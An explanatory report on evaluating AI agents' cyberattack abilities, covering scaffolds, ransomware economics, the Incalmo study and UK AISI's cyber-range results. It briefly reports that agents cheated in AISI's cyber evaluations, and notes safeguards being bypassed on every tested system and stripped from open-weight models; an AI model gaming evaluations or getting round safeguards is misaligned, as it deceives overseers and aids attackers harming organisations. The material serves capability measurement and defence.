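# Testing AI agents on cyberattacks and ransomware

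## What is being tested: AI agents, simulated networks and ransomware

Researchers test AI agents on cyberattacks by giving a language model hacking tools, connecting it to a simulated computer network and recording how far it gets without human help. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and specialist security firms run them too. Much of the concern is about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. A ransomware attack involves a long series of technical and commercial steps. No single test covers them all, so a result means little unless the reader knows which steps the test included.

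### Agents and scaffolds

An *agent*, in this field, is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by running tools and reading their output. The model cannot do this alone. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, describe a bare model as a next-token predictor: it continues a text, and has no built-in means of running a program or keeping a lasting memory. A *scaffold* supplies these. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or exhausts its *token budget*, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

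DeepRed, a test built by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, has a fairly typical layout. The agent controls a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, with ordinary security tools. A private link connects this machine to a second one, the target. The agent may search the web, but a filter removes known solutions from the results. After each attempt, the researchers save the full log and reset both machines so nothing left over from one attempt can help the next.

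The scaffold makes a large difference to the score. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, testers spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The institute's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and budget, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

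### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose an intruder has obtained one employee's password, which gives access to one machine inside the company's network. This initial access is called a *foothold*. From there the intruder surveys the network, finds the credentials of more powerful accounts, and uses them to reach other machines, which is called *lateral movement*. When the intruder reaches the file servers and backups, they copy out valuable data and encrypt or destroy what remains. These ordered stages, from first survey to final harm, make up the *attack chain*. In practice, intruders repeat parts of it many times because they have to survey the network again from each new machine.

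The common vocabulary for these stages comes from MITRE, a US non-profit. Its ATT&CK catalogue sorts attackers' behaviour into *tactics*, which are goals such as stealing passwords, and lists the techniques that serve each one. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Older papers use 14 tactics, because until April 2026 a single tactic, Defense Evasion, covered both hiding from defenders and disabling their tools. The table groups the 15 tactics and shows what a test normally does with each group.

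| Part of the intrusion | ATT&CK tactics | Usual treatment in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Reconnaissance, Resource Development | Mostly absent: testers name the target and supply an equipped machine |
| Entry | Initial Access | Often skipped: many tests start the agent with a foothold |
| Control of machines | Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access | Central, except persistence, which matters little in a network that exists for a few hours |
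| Exploring and spreading | Discovery, Lateral Movement, Command and Control | Central |
| Avoiding defenders | Stealth, Defense Impairment | Counts only if someone or something is watching |
| Taking data | Collection, Exfiltration | Common, with invented files |
| Harm | Impact | Usually a stand-in, such as reaching a marked file |

In real extortion cases, attackers also spend much of their effort on the activities in the middle rows. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a quarterly review by a firm that handles such incidents for victims, found lateral movement in 76% of the firm's cases from April to June 2026 and data theft in 76%, with heavy overlap between the two. Encryption and other disruption were less common.

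### How ransomware crime is organised

Different people usually write the ransomware and carry out the break-in. In the most common arrangement, *ransomware as a service*, a core group of operators runs a platform, and other criminals, the *affiliates*, break into victims' networks and carry out the attacks. NCSC and NCA's *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper by Britain's cyber security centre and its crime agency, lists what the platform offers: a fresh build of the malware for each victim, often a portal for negotiating with the victim, and a *leak site* where affiliates can publish stolen files. The group behind Conti instead paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission, and small gangs buy the code, which cost as little as $2,000 for one well-known strain.

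Affiliates keep most of the money because they do more of the work and need more skill. The NCSC and NCA reported that operators took about 45% until shortly before 2023, and that their share was falling. In a recent US case it was 20%, according to SecurityWeek. The three affiliates in that case took about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim, then split their share three ways and laundered it, according to the Justice Department. After the operators' 20%, each man would have received about $320,000.

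Affiliates can also buy access instead of breaking in themselves. *Initial access brokers* break into many companies, check what access they have gained, and sell it. The operators and affiliates of Medusa, a ransomware service with more than 500 victims by April 2026, offer brokers between $100 and $1 million, according to CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025), a US government advisory updated in August 2026. The lower end is more typical. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites an average price of $439 in 2026, down from about $1,400 in 2023. A test that gives the agent a foothold is therefore more realistic than it sounds, because a criminal can buy roughly the same starting point for a few hundred dollars, although much of the cheap access on sale restricts what the buyer can do.

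Most groups now practise *double extortion*. The *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023), a US handbook for defenders, applies the term to attackers who encrypt a victim's data and also threaten to release a stolen copy. Good backups let the victim restore the data but don't prevent its release. Some gangs skip encryption, particularly against hospitals and law firms, where privacy is a particular concern. The attackers then set a deadline and negotiations begin. Affiliates may negotiate themselves, but Medusa's developers sometimes take over when an affiliate is new or inexperienced. If the victim pays, the criminals still have to pass the cryptocurrency through a series of exchanges before they can spend it. The people involved often stay in the trade after a brand disappears, and eucrim's *IOCTA 2026*, a summary of Europol's annual threat assessment, notes that affiliates and administrators often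 work across several brands.

Most victims refuse to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that 28% paid in 2025, a record low. Coveware found that 15% paid in the second quarter of 2026 in cases that involved only data theft. Victims refuse partly because nobody can verify a criminal's promise to delete files. When police took down the LockBit group in 2024, they found that it had kept the data of victims who had paid. The median payment was $59,565 in 2025 according to Chainalysis, and $150,000 in the spring of 2026 according to Coveware. These figures differ because Chainalysis traces payments on the blockchain, while Coveware counts its own clients.

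An agent that encrypts every machine in a simulated network has completed the technical part of a crime that, more often than not, brings in no money. Tests usually leave out the bargaining, the victim's decision whether to pay and the laundering. They also tend to leave out the deception that criminals use to get in. Phishing and other deception were the most common way in among Coveware's cases that quarter, and one gang telephoned law firms pretending to be IT support and sometimes walked into the office. The simulated networks do cover the affiliate's work between gaining a foothold and causing harm, which is worth measuring because criminals find it the hardest part to buy ready-made.

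### From question sets to cyber ranges

The simplest test of cyber skill is a set of questions with known answers. It takes few resources to run and a program can grade it, but it measures only knowledge, and a model that can explain an attack may still be unable to carry one out.

Researchers borrowed the *capture-the-flag task* (CTF) from human competitions. A CTF is a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver proves success by recovering a hidden string called the flag. In 2024, two collections, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, turned these puzzles into standard tests for language models. Cybench broke its tasks into subtasks because models of that period rarely finished a whole task.

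Those benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular, a testing firm that works with the large AI developers, also tested models on its own hard, unpublished puzzles. Scores stayed close to zero until the middle of 2025, then rose to about 60% by late autumn. These results are better evidence because solutions to public puzzles may have been in a model's training data. Irregular's later article, *FrontierCyber*, describes models as saturating many of the established tests, which means that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), reports that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years"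 are saturated in months.

Some tests still produce low scores. The best model in DeepRed completed only 35% of the checkpoints on ten puzzles of low to moderate difficulty. But DeepRed tested only models that cost at most $5 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the figure describes mid-priced models rather than frontier ones.

Testers needed something harder partly because the existing tests were saturated, and partly because a puzzle isolates a single skill, while an intrusion requires many in sequence. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) called the existing tests ad hoc and proposed examining the entire attack chain, partly so that defenders would know where to concentrate. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* also argues for moving from tasks to scenarios. The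 result is the *cyber range*, a simulated network of several machines in which testers can rehearse a whole attack and measure its progress.

Ranges stayed unsolved for longer than puzzles, though not for very long. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report found that models were getting better at capturing the easiest of the first three flags in a nine-flag range but seldom captured the other two. The institute has since reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's ranges. Some newer tests remove the help that ranges still give. FrontierCyber uses real systems with their defences left on and has no *planted route*, a weakness that builders deliberately leave to make a range solvable.

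### Why a chain is harder than its links

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the longer of its two ranges, a simulated company network, has 32 steps. If an agent had to complete 32 steps in a row, each with an independent probability *p* of success, and any failure ended the attempt, its chance of finishing would be *p*³².

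| Success at each step | Success over all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 19% |
| 98% | about 52% |
| 99% | about 72% |

A gain of four percentage points per step nearly quadruples the chance of completing the whole sequence, though it would hardly show on a benchmark of single tasks. To finish nine times in ten, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.7% at every step. This is why agents could score well on CTFs but poorly on ranges in 2025. It also means that range scores can rise sharply after a modest improvement in the underlying model.

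The formula does not fit real agents, because a failed step seldom ends the attempt. An agent can read the error message and try something else. If each try has a 95% chance of success and the agent can retry once after a failure, it completes each step 99.75% of the time and the whole chain about 92% of the time, instead of 19%. The retry raises the success rate without any change in the agent's skill at a single step. This fits Irregular's account of late 2025, in which models usually wrote correct commands but lost track of the network, drifted from the plan, and failed to change course at a dead end.

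Dependence between steps can also lower the result. If an agent always completes the first 31 of 32 steps but completes the last only one time in five, its average is 97.5% per step, and the formula predicts that 44% of attempts will finish. The true figure is 20%. Repeating the attempt helps only if the difficulty is partly luck, because an agent that lacks the necessary skill will stop at the same place every time. Early mistakes can also cause failures later, for example by alerting a defender who then blocks later steps. For these reasons, testers record how far each attempt got as well as how many finished.

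### What a score depends on

Recovery uses tokens, so an agent's progress depends partly on its budget. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress through its ranges, and it saw no plateau. An agent that stops at step 20 may have stopped because it lacked the ability to continue or only because it ran out of budget. The institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* argues that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

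The number of attempts has a similar effect. An agent with a 19% *solve rate*, the share of attempts that reach the final objective, will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 88% of the time. The solve rate is the more relevant number for a gang that attacks hundreds of companies, while the chance of at least one success is more relevant for a gang that can keep trying a single target. However, that target may notice the early failures and block the attacker before the tenth attempt.

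Testers also decide where the agent starts, either outside the network or with a foothold and a working password. They set the objective, and reading one file is much easier than taking over every machine. They choose the tools, and a specialised attack tool can do work that the agent would otherwise have to do itself. Finally, they decide whether to include an *active defender*, a person or program that watches the network and responds. Without one, an agent that is easy to detect gets the same score as a careful one.

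Testers also choose whether to leave on the model's *safeguards*, the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit harmful use of a deployed model. With safeguards off, a test measures what the model could do for someone who had got round them. This is a plausible condition, since the UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, although the time needed rose from ten minutes on one model to more than seven hours on another released six months later. Those trials concerned biological misuse, which is among the best-defended subjects, and the institute usually found other subjects easier. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, cheaply strip out its refusals and switch off the monitoring.

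### Capability, uplift and risk

A range score measures *capability*, which is what an agent can do under stated conditions. *Uplift* is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, and measuring it requires a control group. The UK AI Security Institute has measured uplift in biology, where novices with a language model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with novices who had only the internet. The same agent can give very different uplift to different people. An experienced affiliate who already knows how to cross a network may gain little beyond speed, while a beginner with a purchased password may gain the ability to cross one. A model that writes ransomware adds little for either of them because the code is already for sale.

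*Risk* also depends on the world outside the test: how many people would try an attack, how often they would succeed against real defences, and how much damage would follow. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how several AI developers connect capability to risk through *threat modelling*. They write down a plausible route from a capability to a serious harm, then choose tests and safeguards to match. Quantitative models also put a number on each part of the route.

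Chainalysis counted 50% more claimed ransomware attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but the payments it traced, about $820 million, were nearly level with its first estimate for 2024. Payments also don't measure the harm that attacks cause. One attack in 2025, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times all the ransomware payments Chainalysis traced that year.

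## Carnegie Mellon's Incalmo: attacks on copies of breached networks

At the start of 2025, nearly all published tests of language models' hacking ability involved only a single machine. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) gave models whole networks to attack, two of them modelled on well-known breaches. Most of the group worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and Lucas worked at Anthropic, whose models the group tested alongside those of OpenAI and Google. The models failed almost completely with ordinary tools, but did far better when the researchers put a purpose-built layer of software, called Incalmo, between the model and the network. The scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025 and are now out of date, but the gap between the two conditions still raises the question, for every later test,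 of how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the software around it.

### The test networks

The group's benchmark, MHBench, began with ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The best-known network reproduces the layout, services and flaws described in a public report on the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. That breach compromised the data of about 147 million people, according to CIO Dive. The simulated version has two web servers running software with a known flaw and, on a separate network behind them, 48 databases of invented personal records. One web server holds an unprotected file with credentials for all 48 databases, as a server did in the real breach. The agent starts outside the simulated network and has to break into a web server, find the file and use the credentials to access each database.

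A second network is based on the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The agent starts with a foothold in the office network and has to reach 15 devices that control physical equipment. The other eight networks are invented. Two resemble an ordinary company's network, with web servers, staff machines and databases in separate segments. The rest have simpler layouts from the research literature, such as a chain in which each machine holds the credentials for another.

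All ten networks have a planted attack route, and most have only one. None contains a zero-day, an active defender or a Windows machine. The lack of Windows machines is a large omission for a test meant to resemble company networks.

Singer and colleagues counted an attempt as a full success if the agent reached every goal, such as copying data from all 48 databases, and as a partial success if it reached at least one. They also drew an *attack graph* for each network, which maps the states an attacker can reach, such as controlling the web server, and the actions that lead from one state to another. Each graph has between 125 and 246 states, and the share an agent reached shows how far it got.

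The state counts make the networks look more varied than they are. Most of the 246 states in the Equifax copy come from repeating the same few moves on 48 similar databases. An agent will reach almost none of the states if it cannot get past the web server, and nearly all of them if it finds the credentials and keeps going.

### Why the unaided models failed

In the unaided condition, each model had a machine with standard security tools, the target's address range and a prompt. The researchers tried two prompts, one written with an expert at a leading AI developer. Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made five attempts on every network, and none completed any of them. Sonnet 3.7 Thinking had the only partial success, taking 11 of the 25 files in one of the chain networks. PentestGPT, an earlier system that suggests commands for a person to type, reached no goals when a researcher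 followed its suggestions. The researchers could not test OpenAI's reasoning models of the time because safeguards on the public service stopped the models from carrying out attacks.

Depending on the network, the best attempts reached between 1% and 30% of the states. To find out why, the researchers examined the commands that the models issued in two of the networks. Between 47% and 90% were irrelevant to any working attack. Models tried to guess passwords, for example, or attacked services that had no exploitable flaw. Of the relevant commands, between 6% and 41% contained mistakes, and a small mistake could ruin an attempt. Some models ran a scan with the wrong settings, saw no weakness and gave up on a machine that was a way in.

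The figure for irrelevant commands probably overstates the problem. The researchers judged each command against a minimal solution they had written with full knowledge of the network. An intruder without that knowledge has to try some approaches that fail, and a competent human tester would also have issued plenty of "irrelevant" commands. The badly written commands are clearer evidence of weakness.

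Anthropic later described a more basic failure in a run on the Equifax copy. Sonnet 3.5, with only a command line and standard tools, searched the machine it was working from, decided the environment was too restricted and gave up without ever scanning the target network.

### Five actions in place of a command line

Singer and colleagues concluded that the models were struggling to decide what to do next while also expressing each decision in exact commands, drawn from an enormous range of possibilities. Incalmo separates these two jobs. The model plans with only five actions: scan a network, search a machine for useful information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and copy data out. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, carries out each action. If the action is to move to a certain machine, the program checks which known flaws that machine has, picks a matching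 attack from a library and runs it.

Incalmo also tracks the state of the attack for the agent, so it does far more than the usual scaffold. One component records every machine, service and credential found so far, and another uses that record to list the routes currently open to a given target. An agent at a plain command line has to keep track of all this in the text of its own session.

On the Equifax copy, Sonnet 3.5 started by trying to gain administrator rights on its own machine, where it already had them. It then used Incalmo to scan the outer network, take over a web server and search it, and found the credentials there. It moved to a database, found the records and copied them out, then did the same for the other 47 databases. The whole attack took 54 minutes.

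### Results with the layer

With Incalmo, models reached every goal in five of the ten networks and at least one goal in four more. A network counts among the five if at least one model reached every goal in at least one of five attempts. The best attempt on each network reached between 48% and 100% of its states. Incalmo made the largest difference on the Equifax copy, where four models each reached more than 99% of the states with it and 0.8%, about two of 246, without it.

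Performance did not closely track model size. All six models in the main comparison took some of the Equifax data, and four took all of it. On the Colonial Pipeline network, all but one at least partly succeeded, according to Anthropic's summary. Haiku 3.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the study, used Incalmo to take all 25 files in a chain network where the larger Sonnet 3.5, working without Incalmo, had taken one.

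The models seldom reached every goal reliably. Haiku 3.5 did so in all five attempts on the Colonial Pipeline network, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in four of five on the Equifax copy, but no other pairing of model and network was nearly as consistent. Singer and colleagues reported the best of five attempts, reasoning that an attacker can rerun the system until it works. That is reasonable if nobody is watching the network. Rerunning it would also have been cheap, since even the most expensive attempt cost about $15 in model usage.

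A later version of the study enlarged MHBench to 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines and used newer models. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 with Incalmo and on 3 without it.

### Which parts of the layer mattered

The researchers then tested variants of Incalmo to see which parts were responsible for its performance. The table compares these variants, from the ten-network version of the study, with the two main conditions.

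| What the model worked with | Result |
|---|---|
| Command line and standard tools | One partial success, in one of ten networks |
| Full Incalmo | Every goal in five networks, some goals in four more |
| Incalmo with 19 small actions in place of the five large ones | No goals in any network |
| Incalmo without the model's access to the two bookkeeping services | Full or partial success in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model |
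| Incalmo with Sonnet 3.5 carrying out all the actions as well as planning | No goals in the three networks tried |

The third row is the most informative, because all nine models had working attacks available and still reached nothing. Their 19 small actions came from the same set that Incalmo's own programs used, and included ready-made attacks on known flaws. Evidently, the models had lacked more than attack code at the command line. They also needed something to combine many small steps into one dependable operation. The comparison is a little harsh, because models in this condition could use only the 19 actions and could not improvise. Sonnet 3.7 Thinking did better with a plain command line.

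The last row shows that an agent can handle single parts of an attack and still fail at the whole. When the researchers replaced just one of Incalmo's programs with a Sonnet 3.5 agent, the system could still reach some goals in each of the three networks, depending on which program they replaced. It did so in all three when the agent took over lateral movement, which meant writing its own attacks. When Sonnet 3.5 had to do everything, it reached no goals. In a long chain of steps, moderate unreliability at each step makes overall failure likely. But the researchers also limited each of these agents to ten exchanges per action, because a trial could cost up to $30, and some attempts might have succeeded with a larger budget.

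### Whose score is it?

Nobody intervened during the attempts, and CIO Dive reported that the work showed language models could "autonomously plan and carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human intervention". But people had done a great deal beforehand. The researchers added nine attacks to the attack library by hand, enough to cover the flaws in the original MHBench, and Incalmo's own programs could not exploit flaws the library didn't cover. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the tooling was made with these scenarios in mind, and that Incalmo would need new tools to threaten real networks.

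On this reading, the score measures a conventional attack program in which a language model chooses the next move. The results for small models support this, since adding the layer made much more difference than choosing a larger model. Researchers could test it by running a fixed script that tries all five actions on every machine in turn. Any result that the script could achieve should not be credited to the model.

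Yet the remaining failures were planning errors, which shows that Incalmo left real decisions to the model. In the one network where every model failed, the agent had to scan from the outside and later scan again from the inside to find a management server. Even the best models never made the second scan and went after other targets instead. In the networks they only partly solved, models often reached one goal and stopped, although a query to Incalmo would have shown them further routes. Anthropic similarly concluded that Sonnet 3.5 could reason about strategy when software handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge to manage alone.

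A practical argument for counting the tools is that criminals use ready-made software whenever they can get it, so testing a model without it may understate what they could do with the same model.

The evidence suggests that the result reflects both Incalmo and the model, and that the models of early 2025 made a real but modest contribution. Choosing among five actions, with a service that lists the open routes, is a much smaller task than crossing a network unaided. The implications for misuse depend on who can obtain Incalmo. A novice would gain the most from it, but only if someone else supplied it along with attacks that work on current systems. Singer and colleagues planned to publish Incalmo with a library restricted to the flaws in MHBench, which makes it less useful to a novice.

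About a year after the first results, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 had completed the Equifax copy without the toolkit in two of five attempts, using only a command line and standard tools. The model immediately recognised the flaw in the web software, a famous one from 2017, and wrote a working attack without looking anything up. On five of the nine networks in that round, it still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. General improvement may not explain all of the gain, because Anthropic, aiming to help defenders, had deliberately emphasised cyber skills before releasing the model. In *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) took the result as a sign that automatic exploitation would change the field and that things were "happening fast".

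The 2025 score with Incalmo therefore partly predicted what a later model could do alone. This is a good reason to test models both with and without expert-built tools. The score with ordinary tools shows what a model can do now, and a large gain from expert-built tools suggests which skills the next model might have on its own. Models in 2026 complete whole ranges without a layer like Incalmo, as the UK AI Security Institute found with Mythos Preview.

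## The Last Ones and Cooling Tower: counting steps through a weakly defended network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on two custom-built ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, without a layer like Incalmo. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic had limited access to the model to roughly 50 companies, officially for safety reasons, but some critics dismissed the restriction as publicity, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's results are some of the best public evidence on that dispute, but the ranges are weakly defended and each solve rate comes from only ten attempts.

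### The two networks

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The planned attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no password. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database. The security firm SpecterOps designed and built the ranges, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes AISI's thanks for the work.

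Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. The agent has to get through ordinary IT systems before it can reach the machinery, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck there at first. Their early failures are therefore weak evidence of whether they could attack industrial equipment. Step counts from different ranges also aren't comparable, since the seven-step range stayed unsolved for longer than the 32-step one.

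Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that public puzzles represented defensive monitoring poorly and that AISI wanted ranges with defensive tools. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower still have none, so nobody watches the network and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### What a step count shows

A step is one stage of the attack the designers laid out, and an attempt's score is the number of steps the agent completes before its token budget runs out. The Last Ones has 32 steps, divided into nine milestones that run from initial reconnaissance to full takeover.

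The steps are not equally hard. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or had failed to keep track of a long plan.

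The average number of steps completed shows progress even when every attempt fails, as all did before Mythos Preview. But an average can hide large differences between attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed three of its ten attempts. Those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 and completed none. About four-fifths of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from its three completed attempts.

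The solve rate is closer to what a victim would care about, although an intruder who stops at step 18 may already have stolen passwords and taken control of several machines. AISI's charts also show how far each model got in its best attempt. This result tends to improve with more attempts even if the model stays the same, so the best of ten attempts should be compared only with the best of another ten.

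### Results in April and May 2026

At the end of April, a few weeks after the first Mythos Preview results, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The same post said GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones three times, not two.

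AISI also maintains a suite of narrow tasks, which are CTFs in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In spring 2026 the suite had 95 tasks in four difficulty tiers. The easiest need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest are meant for people with at least ten years in the field. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025.

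| Model | Expert narrow tasks | Average steps, The Last Ones | The Last Ones solved | Cooling Tower solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | about 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 68.6% | 22 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview a score of 73%, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. Both models were well ahead of GPT-5.4, at 52.4%, and Opus 4.7, at 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

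GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview performed about equally on both the narrow tasks and the ranges. Only the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint did noticeably better. Such a jump is plausible because a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long chain, but with only ten attempts it could also be luck.

### How little ten attempts settle

A 95% interval is the range of true solve rates reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten attempts, it runs from the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This calculation, called the exact or Clopper–Pearson method, assumes that the attempts are independent.

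| Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true solve rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for three and six successes overlap across most of their length. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about a 37% chance of a gap this large if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. GPT-5.5's move from two successes to three carries almost no information. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower three times, while the older one never did. This strengthens the case for a real improvement, but by itself that difference would arise by chance about 21% of the time.

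AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%. AISI put the cost of one full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 42 attempts would cost about $3,600. Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, according to The Decoder, or about $18,000 for 42 attempts. That is affordable for one model on one range, but the cost adds up quickly across many models and tests.

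Even so, the three successes show that the model can complete the attack. If the true success rate were only 7%, an attacker who tried 30 similar networks could still expect to take over about two of them.

### What a larger token budget buys

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

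The reason seems to be that longer tasks need more tokens, even for an agent that works efficiently. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. At that rate, a 20-hour range should take tens of millions, which is about the number at which agents first completed one. The relationship is loose, and AISI has checked it only for cyber and software tasks, but it implies that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

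Testers can use a large token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. Several short attempts help when success depends on a lucky start. They would not have helped here, because ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would have used the same 100 million tokens and completed nothing.

Scores on the narrow tasks, like those on the ranges, rise by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the one before. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents solved about 8% of the narrow tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute considered its samples large enough to show this pattern but too small to determine exact success rates.

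A criminal would care more about *cost per success*, which Irregular proposed measuring as the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At five times Opus prices and three successes in ten attempts, each success on The Last Ones would cost at most about $1,400. That is cheap compared with 20 hours of an expert's time, but it excludes the cost of getting into the network and of everything after the takeover.

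### How fast feasible tasks are getting longer

AISI also uses the narrow tasks to estimate the pace of progress. It measures each task's length as the time a human expert would need. Testers timed experts on more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the rest. For each model, AISI fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve falls to 80% is the model's *time horizon*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

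The last stage plots the horizons of the best models against time and fits an exponential curve:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated D at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. An eight-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and a 4.7-month one by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and in May AISI could not say whether they were the start of a faster trend.

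The token cap probably biases the estimate towards slow progress. AISI set it low because the newest models succeed too often without a cap for it to calculate a horizon. But newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low cap holds them back most. For models released in the year before its compute study, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The estimated horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14.

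The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because it involves extrapolation. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its trend in May. Only six tasks lasted eight hours or more, and few of those had human timings. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the low cap, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Tasks that a model always completes can show only its minimum ability. If the experts overestimated how long those six tasks take, the newest models' horizons are too long and progress looks too fast. Cheating could also inflate scores, and AISI has since found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

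The February estimate rests on a small number of models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply doubling every 4.2 months over a similar period. Because METR uses different tasks, the agreement is some evidence that the rapid growth is not limited to AISI's puzzles. Neither trend measures how soon agents will be able to cross a defended network.

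### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its public release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to settle the dispute in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index.

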